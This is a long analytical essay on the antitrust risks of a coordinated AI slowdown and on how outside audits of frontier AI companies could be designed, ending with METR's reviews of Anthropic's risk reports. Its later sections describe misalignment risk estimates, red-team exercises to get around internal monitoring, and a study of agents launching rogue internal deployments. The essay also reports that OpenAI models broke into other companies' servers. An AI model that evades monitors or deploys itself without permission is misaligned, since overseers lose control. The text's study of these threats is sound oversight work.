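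Companies that misjudge whether a coordinated slowdown is legal risk large damages, because private plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses. If a court found that a slowdown had cost ten million subscribers $20 each, the companies would owe $600 million. State attorneys general can also sue, whatever the federal authorities decide.

Felstead also notes that an effective pause needs firm commitments, notification, verification and consequences for cheating, but each of these helps a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed and what its terms were. The pause game raises the same problem, because the 50% detection rate that makes pausing worthwhile would normally require the companies to watch each other closely.

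European law poses the same basic difficulty. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and expressly lists those that "limit or control" technical development. It allows exceptions for agreements that bring wider benefits, but the companies must show that consumers get a fair share of those benefits and that the restriction is indispensable.

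The first lawsuit came within about a week of Amodei's September essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI, and based their complaint on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Scripps News, 2026) describes the alleged victims as paid subscribers. Publicly supporting a slowdown is not the same as agreeing to one, and OpenAI released a stronger flagship model two months later, which would be unusual for a company that had agreed to slow down. But the suit shows that public talk about coordination can be enough to expose companies to legal costs.

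### What the authorities have said

American officials have mostly been hostile. On 15 September, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulations and an antitrust exemption. He argued that regulation would raise barriers to new competitors while the exemption freed existing ones from competing with each other. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. President Trump also resisted calls for a slowdown and attacked Anthropic, according to Kahn (2026), in *Push for AI regulation mounts*.

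By October, AI companies had approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Law360 reported the administration's response under the title *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat" is business slang for whatever keeps competitors out.

Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior US official said in September that enforcers needed to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. The European Union's antitrust chief said that competition mitigates AI risk, which is nearly the opposite of the companies' premise that competition creates it. None of these remarks is a ruling, so a company planning a joint pause would still not know how an authority would treat it.

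Formal guidance could settle some of this. By June, the Justice Department and the FTC had opened a joint inquiry into their guidance on collaboration between competitors, and several submissions discussed AI safety. Guidelines could describe when a pause would be judged under the rule of reason instead of being treated as automatically illegal.

Antitrust specialists seem to prefer agency guidance to an exemption. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of experts whether safety cooperation needs an exemption. Most opposed one, and the most common answer was that guidance would be enough. One thought even guidance should not let agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition, a trade-off the engineers' case arguably forbids. Another pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.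 The Chamber chose the panel and published its answers anonymously, so the answers are only a rough guide to opinion in the field.

### Designs that lower the legal risk

Separate promises carry the least legal risk. If each company publishes its own policy and decides for itself when to pause, there is no agreement to prosecute. Felstead objects that a lone pause achieves little, but companies that make separate promises can still know about each other's. In the pause game, A is deterred from cheating by the likelihood that B would find out and resume racing. B needs evidence to do this, but it doesn't need a contract. If each company independently let outsiders publish whether it was keeping its own policy, its rivals could respond. Promises worded as offers ("we will stop if you do") are riskier, since a plaintiff could present them as an invitation to collude.

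Using a common auditor falls in the middle. The companies would have no contract with one another, and the auditor could keep each company's technical secrets from the others. But if one company's failed test stops another company's product, Felstead thinks the arrangement still works much like a joint restraint. The risk would presumably be lower if the auditor only warned the other companies and let each decide what to do, but a warning would be easier to ignore.

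Companies can cooperate in many ways that don't affect the pace of development. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint safety testing, sharing information and pooling resources, and worries that fear of antitrust scrutiny deters even beneficial work. Some of that fear may be excessive. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for collective safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests, because several existing legal routes offer different degrees of protection. One member of the Chamber's panel suggested a standard-setting organisation.

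Companies with a specific plan can ask the Justice Department to state in a business review letter whether it intends to challenge the plan, or they can ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. A favourable answer would be reassuring but would not stop a private plaintiff or a state from suing.

A government can also convene the companies itself. The White House accord of September 2026 included six of them, and Amodei counts it as support for outside evaluators across the industry. An agreement to hire auditors is much easier to defend under antitrust law than one to sell less, but official encouragement does not make either immune. In 1940, in a case about oil companies, the Supreme Court held that officials' tacit approval would not have made a price-fixing scheme lawful.

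Legislation would remove most of the problem, because companies are not conspiring when they obey the same law. US law also generally protects companies that lobby together for such a law. This may explain why Amodei moved from industry coordination in September to draft legislation in November. Some of the groundwork exists in Europe. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Europe had already made much of his September plan law in August 2025. In June, Felstead considered legislation the cleanest answer but the least likely in the near term.

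### Who gains from a slowdown

Critics say the leading companies want to slow down out of commercial self-interest. *Anthropic Armageddon*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that Amodei's fears conveniently crush his competition. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse, but they also propose a structure for safety talks, so they object more to the exemption than to the talks. Amodei gave the critics some support when he wrote that coordinated pacing would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

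The usual reply is that Anthropic has accepted costs before anyone else had to. This has some force, since a six-week delay and a halt to general releases both have costs. But investors did not seem alarmed, as Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Parekh. One morning's trading proves little, but it doesn't support the idea that the company had made a great sacrifice.

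Motives are hard to establish, but it is easier to work out how a rule would affect the companies' ranking. A fixed ceiling on capability hurts the leader most, because it has to stop while the others catch up. A rule that slows everyone by the same proportion keeps the leader in front. A 90-day wait after every significant advance could have either effect, depending on whether the law measured the advance against the best model in the world or the company's own last model. Critics who suspect Anthropic of self-dealing could check which version it supports.

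A slightly different worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. The companies would be helping to write tests that they are well placed to pass. Fixed compliance costs also favor large companies. An audit that costs $20 million takes 0.04% of the revenue of a company earning $50 billion a year and 20% of the revenue of one earning $100 million. Limiting the rules to companies at or near the frontier, as Amodei proposes, spares most start-ups, but not those about to become serious competitors, which the incumbents would most like to slow down.

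A government could reduce the danger of capture by writing the tests itself, charging for audits in proportion to revenue and reviewing the thresholds regularly. It would still depend on the companies for much of its technical knowledge. Even so, the danger does not justify leaving the companies alone, because they would then write all of the rules. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" and urged Congress to act, according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

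Support among the companies is also weaker than it looks. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed Amodei's September call within hours. But by December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) described a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. It is much easier to endorse a slowdown in general than a law that specifies a number of days.

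### Developers outside the deal

An agreement between American companies leaves out Chinese developers and anyone who publishes model weights. The Anthropic Institute itself warned that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, dissented from the September call, and Parekh describes him as having opposed Amodei all year on China and open-source AI. Huang, like Amodei, has a stake in the outcome, because Nvidia would sell fewer chips if AI development slowed.

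Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If Chinese companies keep up their present pace, every month of delay that the Americans gain by slowing down shortens that lead by a month. At half speed, the Americans would use up a nine-month lead in eighteen months and gain nine months for safety work. In September, Amodei hoped for "an extra year or two", but even one year would use up the largest lead he describes.

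There are three ways around this, none of them certain. Followers may slow down when leaders do, because they will have fewer proven methods to copy. Export controls on chips, which Amodei wants to tighten, could lengthen the lead, although they may also make China less willing to cooperate. Or China could agree to limits of its own. In his November essay, Amodei welcomes White House steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would be much less than a shared limit, but it would let the two governments warn each other.

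Open-weight models are harder to include in any deal because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. The best response is probably to use the time before they catch up. If a company's unreleased model finds security flaws faster than any human team, the company could spend a pause helping software makers fix them. A freely available model with the same skill would then find fewer flaws to exploit. This would make the pause useful even if outsiders never joined it, but only for dangers that somebody can defend against within months. Fixing a web browser takes days, while preparing hospitals for an engineered disease could take years.

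## Arranging an outside audit of the commitment

A company's rivals are more likely to match its restraint if someone they trust has checked it. In *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) describe how an outside reviewer could establish whether a company follows its own framework. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to also judge a company's practices against regulations and industry best practice. Some of their co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and similar organisations, which would gain from a larger market for audits but also know what today's assessments miss.

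Whoever arranges an audit has at least seven choices to make.

| Choice | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| What the auditor examines | The published policy, or one model | The whole company, including internal models and safety decisions |
| Standard | The policy's own wording | Specific checks fixed in advance, plus an outside standard |
| Access | Documents the company picks | Records, staff and systems the auditor picks |
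| Auditor | One firm with little knowledge of AI, or with other business at the company | A team that knows both auditing and AI and has no stake in the company |
| Payer | The company, which can hire someone else next year | An insurer, an industry levy or a public fund |
| Readers of the report | Management | The board and a regulator in full, the public with limited redactions |
| Timing | Whenever the company likes | A fixed schedule, extra reviews after major events, and constant monitoring of whatever changes fast |

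### What the auditor examines, and against what standard

A written policy is the easiest thing to audit because anyone can read it. Reading the policy can show that its promises are too vague to test, but not whether the company keeps them. An auditor can also examine the process (whether staff took the steps the policy requires), the model (what it can do and whether its safeguards hold) or the company's conduct (what it trained, used and released).

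A clean audit of one part of a company's AI work can mislead people about the rest, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. An auditor might test the public product thoroughly while a riskier model runs inside the company, as one did at OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in. The company might also give the model a new tool a week after the audit, or protect its public service well but leave the model's weights exposed. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend auditing the company as a whole, including how it uses its computing hardware and who makes its safety decisions.

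A compliance review also doesn't assess whether the policy itself is good enough. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, so a reviewer could find that the company had fully complied and learn nothing about that danger. Assessing the policy requires a separate review, which Homewood and colleagues call an adequacy review.

Vague wording makes even compliance hard to judge. For example, Anthropic wrote that it "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions, and it complies with that sentence whether or not it consults anyone. A reviewer can grade such wording as it stands, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation.

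The reviewer can get further with a control framework, which turns each commitment into an objective and a list of things to check. For the objective that a safety case stays accurate after release, the sample list includes two named people who monitor it, a quarterly review of likely threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer tests a sample of these and records a yes or no. This makes the result much harder to manipulate, though a company could still name two monitors who never look at anything. The company, or a firm it hires, would also normally write the list, so a strong arrangement would let the reviewer add checks.

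### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same verdict based on very different amounts of evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much to trust a result.

| Level | Time and rough cost | Access | What it can find | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The model through an ordinary programming interface, and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Undisclosed models, well-hidden abilities, any deliberate concealment |
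| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Some access to the model's internals, samples of logs, compute records, unredacted safety cases, staff from several departments | Negligence, cherry-picked test results | Secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, systems, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
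| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, inspections at short notice by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The levels differ mainly in what the auditor takes on trust. At AAL-1, the auditor trusts most of what the company says. At AAL-2, the auditor draws its own conclusions from direct evidence but assumes that its samples are typical and that nobody is actively deceiving it. At AAL-3, the assumptions are that the monitoring works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent.

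They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Those levels would catch a careless company but would not be enough for a joint pause, which depends on rivals being likely to catch a company that cheats. A pause seems to need at least AAL-3, which they did not expect to be ready before early 2027, and then only if significant investment began soon. They expected AAL-4 no earlier than late 2027 and think it may one day be needed to verify cooperation between the United States and China.

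The largest developers should be able to afford an audit, even if these estimates, which the paper calls very uncertain, are several times too low. Finding enough qualified people and giving them access safely are harder.

### Checking one promise at two depths

Suppose a company promises "no internal deployment above threshold X without safeguard Y". X might be a level of hacking skill, and Y might be monitoring everything the model does with its tools. The auditor has to establish that the company knows which of its models are above X, that nobody used one before Y was running, that Y works, and that nobody made an exception.

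| | Low level (about AAL-1) | High level (about AAL-3) |
|---|---|---|
| Records | The policy; an organisation chart; a summary of the test results; the form approving internal use; a signed statement that the company kept the promise | All of these, plus full test results including discarded runs, an inventory of models, compute records, logs of who used each model and when, every change to Y's settings, incident reports, and staff messages about exceptions |
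| Interviews | The executive responsible and the head of testing | Also the engineers who ran the tests, the first people to use the model, and the staff who grant access; the auditor picks them and talks to them in private |
| System access | The finished model that the company names, and a demonstration of Y | Every version of the model, with and without safeguards; a live view of the monitoring; permission to attack Y without warning; an alert whenever someone switches Y off |
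| What a clean result supports | The auditor saw no sign of a breach involving this model | No model above X ran without Y during the period, unless someone defeated the records |

Imagine that twelve engineers start using the model on a Friday, before the monitoring works with their software, and that Y goes live on the following Monday. The approval form is dated Monday, and the executive who signed the statement doesn't know that the engineers started early. The company would pass a low-level audit without anyone lying to the auditor. In a high-level audit, the auditor would find the breach by comparing the access log with the record of when Y started. The engineers might reply that they were testing the model, not deploying it, so the company and the auditor need to agree on what "deployment" means before the audit starts.

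The size of the sample also affects whether an auditor finds a violation. If 1% of the sessions in a very long log broke the rule, an auditor who checked 50 at random would have about a 39% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). With 300 sessions, the chance rises to 95%. Both figures assume that the log is complete and that the auditor, not the company, draws the sample.

A company may refuse to hand over some of this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors, like financial auditors, to count a refusal against the company unless it has a good reason. Sometimes it does, because giving outsiders access creates risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. An auditor who works for several developers could also carry trade secrets from one to another.

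Other industries have ways to limit the risk. Auditors can read documents in a guarded room, work on computers the company issues, and split the job so that no one person sees everything. The auditor must also keep its test questions secret from the company. Researchers have tried a setup that hides the model from the tester and the tests from the company. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute took part, but so far it has been tried only on small systems outside production.

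### Who does the audit, and who pays

No existing kind of firm has all the skills this audit needs. Homewood and colleagues compare six kinds and rate the Big Four accounting firms (KPMG, EY, PwC and Deloitte) highly on everything except knowledge of AI. Evaluation groups such as METR know AI well, but had never carried out a compliance review when the comparison came out in May 2025. The obvious answer is to combine the two under one lead auditor who takes responsibility for the result, because in a loose partnership each firm can blame the other for what they missed.

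Qualified auditors are scarce. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated the whole specialised workforce at a few hundred full-time staff, including 21 to 50 at METR, 15 to 20 at Apollo Research, and more than 100 technical staff at the UK AI Security Institute. If continuous auditing took 20 specialists per company, six companies would need 120. Many of the best-qualified people also own shares in AI companies from earlier jobs. Excluding them all might leave too few auditors, so Brundage and colleagues propose barring lead auditors from holding shares in the company they audit and requiring the rest of the team to disclose theirs.

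Companies usually choose and pay their own auditors, an arrangement that has repeatedly caused problems in other industries. A contract can forbid any link between the fee and the findings, but the auditor will still want to be hired again. AI evaluators also worry that a company could deny them access to its next model after an unwelcome report.

Auditing rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A specialist AI auditor could hardly stay below either limit. Even if it worked for all six signatories of the White House accord and earned equal fees from them, each would supply about 17% of its income. The auditor would need clients other than frontier AI companies, or the rules would need to set a higher limit.

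The money for audits could instead come from insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, or fees from customers in sensitive fields such as health care. Insurers look attractive because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to care whether a disaster is very large or catastrophic. A public fund avoids that problem but depends on politicians to keep it independent. Brundage and colleagues found little evidence on how well any of these options work and didn't recommend one, though they wanted progress on the question by the end of 2026.

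### Who reads the report, and what follows from it

Homewood and colleagues combine the choices into three packages. In the minimalist package, an accounting firm reads high-level documents and grades the company against the framework's own wording, on no fixed schedule. The company announces that a review took place and does not have to delay anything because of it. The middle package adds an evaluation firm, internal procedures, staff interviews and a short list of controls. Reviews happen every year, the public learns the overall result, and the company delays certain actions until it complies in a few key areas. In the comprehensive package, the reviewers also see technical systems, the public gets a summary report, and the list of key areas is longer.

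They consider either of the first two packages feasible for a leading company commissioning its first review. The company would learn something about itself from the minimalist package, but outsiders should give that package almost no weight, because a company could fail the review, truthfully announce that it had taken place, and carry on as before. Even under the comprehensive package, the company decides beforehand which actions a bad result would delay, and none of the three packages changes who pays.

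An annual review suits matters that change slowly, such as who reports to whom, but it encourages staff to behave better only when reviewers are due. It also fits poorly with rules that change as often as Anthropic's, since the auditor would first have to work out which version applied on which day. Brundage and colleagues suggest that each finding should list the facts it depends on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and lapse when one of them changes.

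### The White House accord and its deadlines

The accord of 29 September 2026 asks for four layers of checking, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, and an outside auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes the problems they find. The structure is sound in principle, and it covers training as well as release.

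*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists three tasks the companies agreed to complete by 31 December: forming the internal team, hiring the auditor, and announcing a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each company should have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting on compliance.

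The auditor's contract therefore comes a month before the standards. An auditor that helped write them in January would be checking its own work. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The list of deadlines also leaves out how much access they get and who will read their reports. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm to spend three weeks testing a public chatbot, which would be AAL-1 at best.

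The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under audit will have a large part in writing them. Basu sums up the administration's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that breaks its promises may still face some legal risk, because the FTC can act against firms that deceive consumers. The FTC's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the task force that met with the companies to agree on the dates.

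### Anthropic's embedded evaluators

Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access much like an employee's. The company also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

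The Ukrainian news site InternetUA gives more of the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed.

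That last term is useful and takes little effort, and other companies could copy it. It lets Anthropic protect real secrets while making it embarrassing to redact something merely because it looks bad. But if METR sees roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors see, it will probably also miss whatever the rest of the company keeps from those assessors.

A month before these terms appeared, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, saying that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties might have to step aside.

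The right to publish partly addresses this, because a critical report could hurt a company that is selling shares. But the bank supervisors in Amodei's comparison work for the state, and a bank can't dismiss them. Replacing METR with people who have no ties to the industry would also be difficult, because few such people could do the work.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but its business includes helping other firms adopt AI, so it has some interest in customers trusting the models. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture but considers pooled or government funding better. Anthropic also concedes that no standards yet exist for what embedded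 evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### What the law requires

American states have so far required more disclosure than auditing. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. As enacted, it also requires them to disclose the extent to which they used outside evaluators, which puts some pressure on companies to use them but doesn't oblige them to. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report an incident. Fines for a first violation reach $1 million, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion.

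Illinois went further in July 2026 with a statute that the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Until those audits start in 2028, American companies will mostly decide for themselves how deep an audit goes, and their practices may well shape what the Illinois auditors consider normal.

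The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already calls for independent outside evaluation, including after a model is on the market. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign are presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. In January, Brundage and colleagues noted that Meta and the Chinese developers had not signed. They also point out that the duty applies only as far as a company can find qualified evaluators. There are only a few hundred specialists in the world, so some companies will be able to say honestly that they could not find any.

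### Who may speak to an evaluator

Auditors learn a great deal from talking to employees. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have kept from their senior managers. But employees may also keep quiet because they fear retaliation, hold valuable shares or don't know what their confidentiality agreements allow. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 gave employees across the industry a new reason to be careful.

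OpenAI brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and METR published a detailed report in late August. On 2 October, Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) described reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and that some of the information allegedly shared may have gone to an outside safety organisation.

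A week later, both sides gave their accounts (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, but did not describe what they had shared.

Korbak said he was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job and that nobody gave him further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. According to a letter the three sent to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, the three also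 warned that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement, and they urged the company to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors in.

The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. The accounts are partly compatible, since someone whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still send it something that company policy forbids. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details of a personnel case that involves confidential material. But whatever its motives, other employees can't tell what the policy forbade sharing, so the safest course for them is to tell evaluators less.

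As enacted, California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities, or people inside the company with the power to deal with it. It does not list private evaluators such as METR among those recipients, even when the company has invited them in.

A company's contract with its evaluator could name the subjects that any employee may discuss without asking first and the few categories, such as customer data, that nobody may share. It could appoint someone outside the management chain to decide doubtful cases within a day. It could also give the evaluator the right to know when the company disciplines an employee the evaluator has interviewed, and to say so in its report. Wider freedom to talk would probably lead to some leaks. A company with real secrets would want the forbidden categories to be broad, but it would at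 least have to write them down before firing anyone for violating them.

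## What outside reviews have been able to establish

An outside review of an AI company can support three different conclusions, which are easy to confuse: that the company did what it said, that what it said was enough, or that its model is safe. Suppose a company promises to run ten tests for sabotage before its staff use a new model. It may keep its promise even though the tests leave out the most likely kind of sabotage, and the model may still be harmless. Another company may skip half its tests without serious harm because its model is too weak to do much damage.

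Outside reviewers have examined Anthropic most closely. METR's *Updates* lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports between October 2025 and November 2026, and none of any other company's. Anthropic's faults are therefore unusually well documented, but it doesn't necessarily have more of them than other companies do.

### Scores based on public documents

Wang and colleagues tried to judge whether 16 companies had kept the 2023 White House commitments. The companies averaged 53% overall, but only 17% on protecting model weights.

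A score of this kind is most reliable for promises to publish something. If a company promised to report its models' limitations and published nothing, it broke the promise, but a company that publishes nothing about the security of its model weights may still be protecting them. Scores can also be too high, since a company might earn a point for announcing a security programme that barely works.

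For the Future of Life Institute's safety index, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades, which mostly concern whether a company's plans are good enough. Forkast reports results from what appears to be the 2026 edition. Existential safety, which covers controls against catastrophe, was the weakest category across the industry, and no company got more than a C−. Anthropic, the overall leader, got a D+ in that category, as did OpenAI and Google DeepMind, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got an F. The panel also criticised leading companies for weakening or dropping earlier promises to pause.

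A compliance score would miss what that criticism covers, because a company that withdraws a promise to pause has one fewer promise to keep and might even score higher. An index that grades the plans themselves can lower the company's grade for the withdrawal.

The grades are much less useful for judging how dangerous a company's models are, because nobody can convert a D+ into a probability of disaster. DeepSeek's F doesn't mean that its models are riskier than OpenAI's, which are more capable and have already broken into other companies' servers. Stelling and colleagues graded twelve safety frameworks, with a similar limit: they compared the text with good practice in other industries but did not check whether companies followed the frameworks.

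Public documents also can't show what a company hasn't noticed or has chosen to leave out, such as an unreleased model, a discarded test run or an exception that an executive granted by email. In August 2026, according to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in the classifiers meant to block dangerous requests. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic then raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Anyone scoring the company from public documents during those eleven months would have given it credit for its filters.

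### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR sees unpublished material, so it can assess whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions. It began with a pilot in October 2025. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible, and drew on drafts with and without redactions. METR acknowledged then that its methods would not work against a developer trying to game the review. For its March 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version of the report with five extra passages.

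The next review showed that a company can reach a probably correct conclusion with a poor argument. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, this claim rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In May 2026, METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

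Sixteen answers are too few to show that nearly all of a company's researchers agree. Even if 16 researchers chosen at random all said that a model couldn't do their job, at the usual 95% confidence level as many as 17% of the company's researchers might disagree. Correcting for the missing answer, which leaves 15, would raise that to 18%. The miscount therefore makes little difference to the statistics, but a reader of the published summary could not have found it.

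METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating any key field. Much of this evidence appeared after Anthropic released the model in February, so it could not have justified the release, though it could reassure people in May. The review had some effect, since METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report as the two had discussed.

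### The October review of misalignment

In its August 2026 report, Anthropic claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of mid-July, up from "very low" in its previous report. It based this on eight claims, including that its models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities and very unlikely to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment did exist, Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. The case therefore depends heavily on the models being either well aligned or not very capable.

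METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work as relatively lightweight and note that they lacked the much wider access Anthropic gave METR's embedded team. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions after the company's comments.

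The outside reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for their agreement, the models' limited ability, matters more than the agreement itself because that limit will not last as models improve. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being badly misaligned, and a misaligned model of its ability has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is 0.1%. If the next model is capable enough that a misaligned version would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, the overall risk rises to 2%, even though the company is no worse at alignment. Good safeguards might carry over to the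 stronger model, but the company could no longer rely on the model's weakness to keep the risk low.

Jurkovic and colleagues also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version of its report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold them, because a description of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. But the omission made the monitoring look better than it was, and readers of the public version don't know by how much.

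METR has more direct evidence about monitoring from two exercises in which testers attacked it. In March, METR reported that one of its employees had spent three weeks trying to get around some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. In October, it described a similar exercise at OpenAI, by one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities. Such findings help show whether safeguards are good enough, and a company can act on them quickly. They don't show how many weaknesses remain, because testers can't tell how many they missed.

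For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of whether agents inside a company could begin running without its permission, which METR calls a rogue deployment. METR put the same question to all four companies, so none could choose a threat that it was well prepared to discuss. Forkast summarises the report as finding that internal agents had the means, motive and opportunity. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

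Outside reviews depend on companies agreeing to take part. Anthropic's trust can demand an outside review of a risk report, but The Next Web noted after the August report that the trust had not done so.

### The November assessment of AI research

METR had far more access for its next project, which was to find out how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed staff about fifteen times. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

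The internal data covered pretraining, reinforcement learning, the compute used in each area of training, and benchmark scores for unreleased models. METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI was speeding up its work, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. It was checking conclusions that Anthropic had drawn from its own measurements, so it could have missed a mistake in those measurements.

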